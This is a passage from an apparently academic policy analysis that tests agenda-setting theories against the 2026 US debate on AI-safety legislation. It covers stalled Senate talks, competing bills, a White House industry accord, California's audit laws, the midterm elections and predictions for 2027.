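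Thune and Klobuchar had already taken a similar bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The new version might include a "duty of care", which would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were doing so (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).

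OpenAI acted much like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. On September 9 it asked congressional offices by email to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a plan that included mandatory national requirements and global standards, even if they slowed progress.

OpenAI's aims for a law are harder to judge. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants one federal law to override state rules. But Lehane's plan supported state legislation. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, thought the industry was telling politicians to regulate it, but not too much.

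By September 11, the senators negotiating the bill disagreed about how far it should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On September 14, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The next day, Thune wondered aloud whether the bill would gain any support, and his deputy, John Barrasso, said he saw no solution ready for a vote.

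On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said they still had no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could now consider a bill only in the short post-election session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

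### Which stream failed?

The problem stream was mostly in place. Republicans such as Hawley and Thom Tillis took the danger seriously, and Tillis openly rejected the word "hoax". *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found a broader willingness to regulate, but no quick path to a law. However, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fear of extinction overstated, and Republican senators barely discussed AI at their policy lunch on September 15.

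The policy stream had plenty of proposals and no favorite.

| Sponsors | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Possibly create a duty of care. The sponsors had not released a text |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
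| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch", and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Kennedy | Require a kill switch that companies would control |
| Sanders | Ban superintelligence and pause AI development |

Some of these plans conflicted. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Republicans wanted rules that industry had helped write. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills to advance. Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, because he thought nothing larger could pass before the election.

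The politics stream was the least favorable of the three to policy change. The president opposed regulation. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. He signaled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess that lasted past the election. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until safeguards passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

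Politics therefore better explains why no law passed. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Obernolte–Trahan bills already had texts and sponsors from both parties, and they didn't get a vote either. The lack of an agreed text, which was Cruz's explanation, explains only why his committee didn't act. If the three senators had agreed in time, the committee might have approved their bill, but the House would still have been away.

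In the last week of September, after a month of talk about extinction, the only measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election dealt with AI's effect on electricity bills. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

### The White House fills the gap

On the day the talks stalled, the White House announced the executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and an accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Robles reported that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump then created a task force to deal with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

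The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

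The sequence resembles 2023, when the White House also collected voluntary promises because Congress had not passed a law. The accord can't have ended the Senate talks, because they had already been failing for two weeks. It could still weaken the case for a law in 2027 if officials come to believe the auditors have solved the problem.

### Does the failure count against Kingdon?

A skeptic could say that Kingdon's framework failed an easy test. Congress passed nothing despite a visible incident, a famous warning and a company lobbying to be regulated.

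But Kingdon never expected a focusing event to produce a law by itself. In September 2026, the president and the speaker were opposed, and the main bill had no agreed text.

Congress can act quickly when those conditions differ. In June 2022 it passed the first major gun safety law in decades, about a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Then too, it was an election year and the bill needed Republican votes, but President Biden wanted a law and the negotiators settled on modest measures.

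Mucciaroni's objection that Kingdon's framework fits any outcome is weaker here, because the politics were on record beforehand. Trump had fought state AI laws for a year. If Congress had passed a strict law over his objections in three weeks, with no agreed text at the start, that would have been strong evidence against the framework. The framework passed this test, but the test was fairly easy because Congress usually doesn't pass a given bill.

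### Why California could act

Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two AI safety bills by the week of Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, "independent verification organizations" that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to stop unregistered auditors from selling the audits the bill covers.

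The resignation can't explain these laws, because California's legislature had already voted by the end of August, when its regular session ends in even-numbered years. The Hugging Face breach came early enough to affect the final votes, but SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53 had already included outside audits. In Kingdon's terms, legislators had spent two years getting used to the idea.

California's politics were also more favorable than Washington's. Democrats controlled the legislature, and the governor had signed a frontier law the year before. The new laws required little immediately, since their main dates are more than one and more than two years away. Unlike SB 1047, neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down. The small burden on most people is consistent with Downs's theory. The advocates also succeeded in a state after failing in Congress, as they had before,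 which fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory.

Outside auditing then appeared in the White House accord and in two of the bills that members of Congress published in December. The idea may have spread from California, or it may have appeared because auditing is an obvious compromise between letting companies check themselves and having the government check them. No published record shows that the federal drafters copied California.

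### Did AI move votes in November?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Analysts disagreed about how much AI had to do with it.

The pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. But in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also reported that a majority told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue.

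Both results can be right. Buchanan's figure comes from ranking AI against every other reason for a vote, while the NBC question let people call several reasons major and combined AI with data centers, the large, power-hungry buildings where companies run AI systems. Voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centers, and Mills reports little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. People complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the votes are poor evidence that they feared catastrophe.

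Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, 13 had records favorable to AI. That count alone doesn't show that voters cared about AI, because most of the Republicans who kept their seats may also have favored it.

The spending figures have a similar problem, and can't show that the industry's money was useless. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by the industry's political groups lost, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger at data centers had helped the Democrats. But Republicans lost almost everywhere that was competitive, and groups in favor of AI safety or tougher rules outspent the industry's groups, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's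 count.

Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the election, and that the election will still decide what happens to AI. This is the most convincing reading, and Buchanan's poll supports part of it. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can respond to that wish even if it changed few votes.

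### What Congress did by December 5

Members of Congress wrote stronger bills after the election, but Congress had passed none of them by December 5. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three of these bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
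- The FRONTIER Act is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of her bill with Jay Obernolte. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

Unlike the original Obernolte–Trahan bill, none of these bills would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor in early December, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage.

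The SAFE AI Act resembles a plan that Amodei published in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before laboratories used a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would control its own regulator. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's worry about companies that define a problem and then supply the solution also applies here, though a law that let officials halt Anthropic's training would be an unusual form of capture.

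The busiest AI hearings that week were about chips that may have reached China. Members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hilgartner and Bosk would note that three bills on AI risk were competing for attention that week with a scandal that had a villain and a foreign rival.

House Democrats had also been preparing a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the effort, and the party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. The most likely opponents were Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who would have to share their authority.

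Any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His September posts attacked regulation without explicitly threatening a veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would mean 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expected a strong law in the first months of 2027 and guessed that the defeat might persuade Trump to sign one, but admitted that nothing about Trump was certain.

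### Completing the scores for 2025

The events of 2026 determine each theory's score for how AI risk returned after the 2025 surge. Every theory scores 0 for how that surge ended, because no consistent measure shows whether or when attention fell between late 2025 and the summer of 2026.

| Account | Start | End | Policy | Return | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
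| Punctuated equilibrium | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Multiple streams | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Public arenas | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Real developments | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Three of the four theories score a point on the return of public attention, because an incident came before the rise in attention, officials cited it, and a surprising messenger made the danger dramatic again. Punctuated equilibrium scores 0 because the new venues, such as the proposed select committee, came after the alarm.

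Downs gets 0 because the evidence conflicts. Parts of the issue did become tied to electricity bills and jobs, as he would have expected. But he expected revivals to be weak, and officials were much more alarmed than in 2025. His explanation for decline also did poorly. In mid-September the president and the speaker warned the country that regulation would cause bankruptcies and lose the lead over China, but voters still wanted a crackdown in November.

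The policy scores do not change. California's laws, like SB 53, fit both Kingdon's theory and that of Baumgartner and Jones. The benchmark predicted tighter rules after an incident, which roughly happened in California's legislature but not in Congress.

### What each account predicts for 2027

| Account | Prediction for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | A long debate teaches people what strict limits would cost them, and support falls before a strict law passes. A modest law may get through. | Support for strict limits holds up after months of argument about their cost |
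| Punctuated equilibrium | New committee leaders, and perhaps a select committee, keep AI risk in front of Congress. Federal policy changes a lot or hardly at all. | Congress passes a series of small, regular measures |
| Multiple streams | A window opens in January. Any law closely follows a draft from 2026, and none passes unless Trump relents or enough Republicans desert him. | Congress passes a radical measure that specialists had not discussed |
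| Public arenas | Warnings from company insiders become stale, and the Nvidia investigation and the 2028 campaign take up space. | Another resignation like Coxon's gets just as much attention |
| Real developments | Attention and rules follow advances and incidents, whichever party controls Congress. | Attention fades while AI keeps advancing, or a serious incident passes almost unnoticed |

Another serious incident early in 2027 would make the accounts harder to separate, because nearly all of them allow for a rise in attention after one. Several months with neither an incident nor a major advance would separate them better. The benchmark would then predict less attention everywhere, including in Congress, whereas Baumgartner and Jones would expect hearings to continue after news coverage had fallen, because a select committee with a staff and a mandate needs subjects to investigate.
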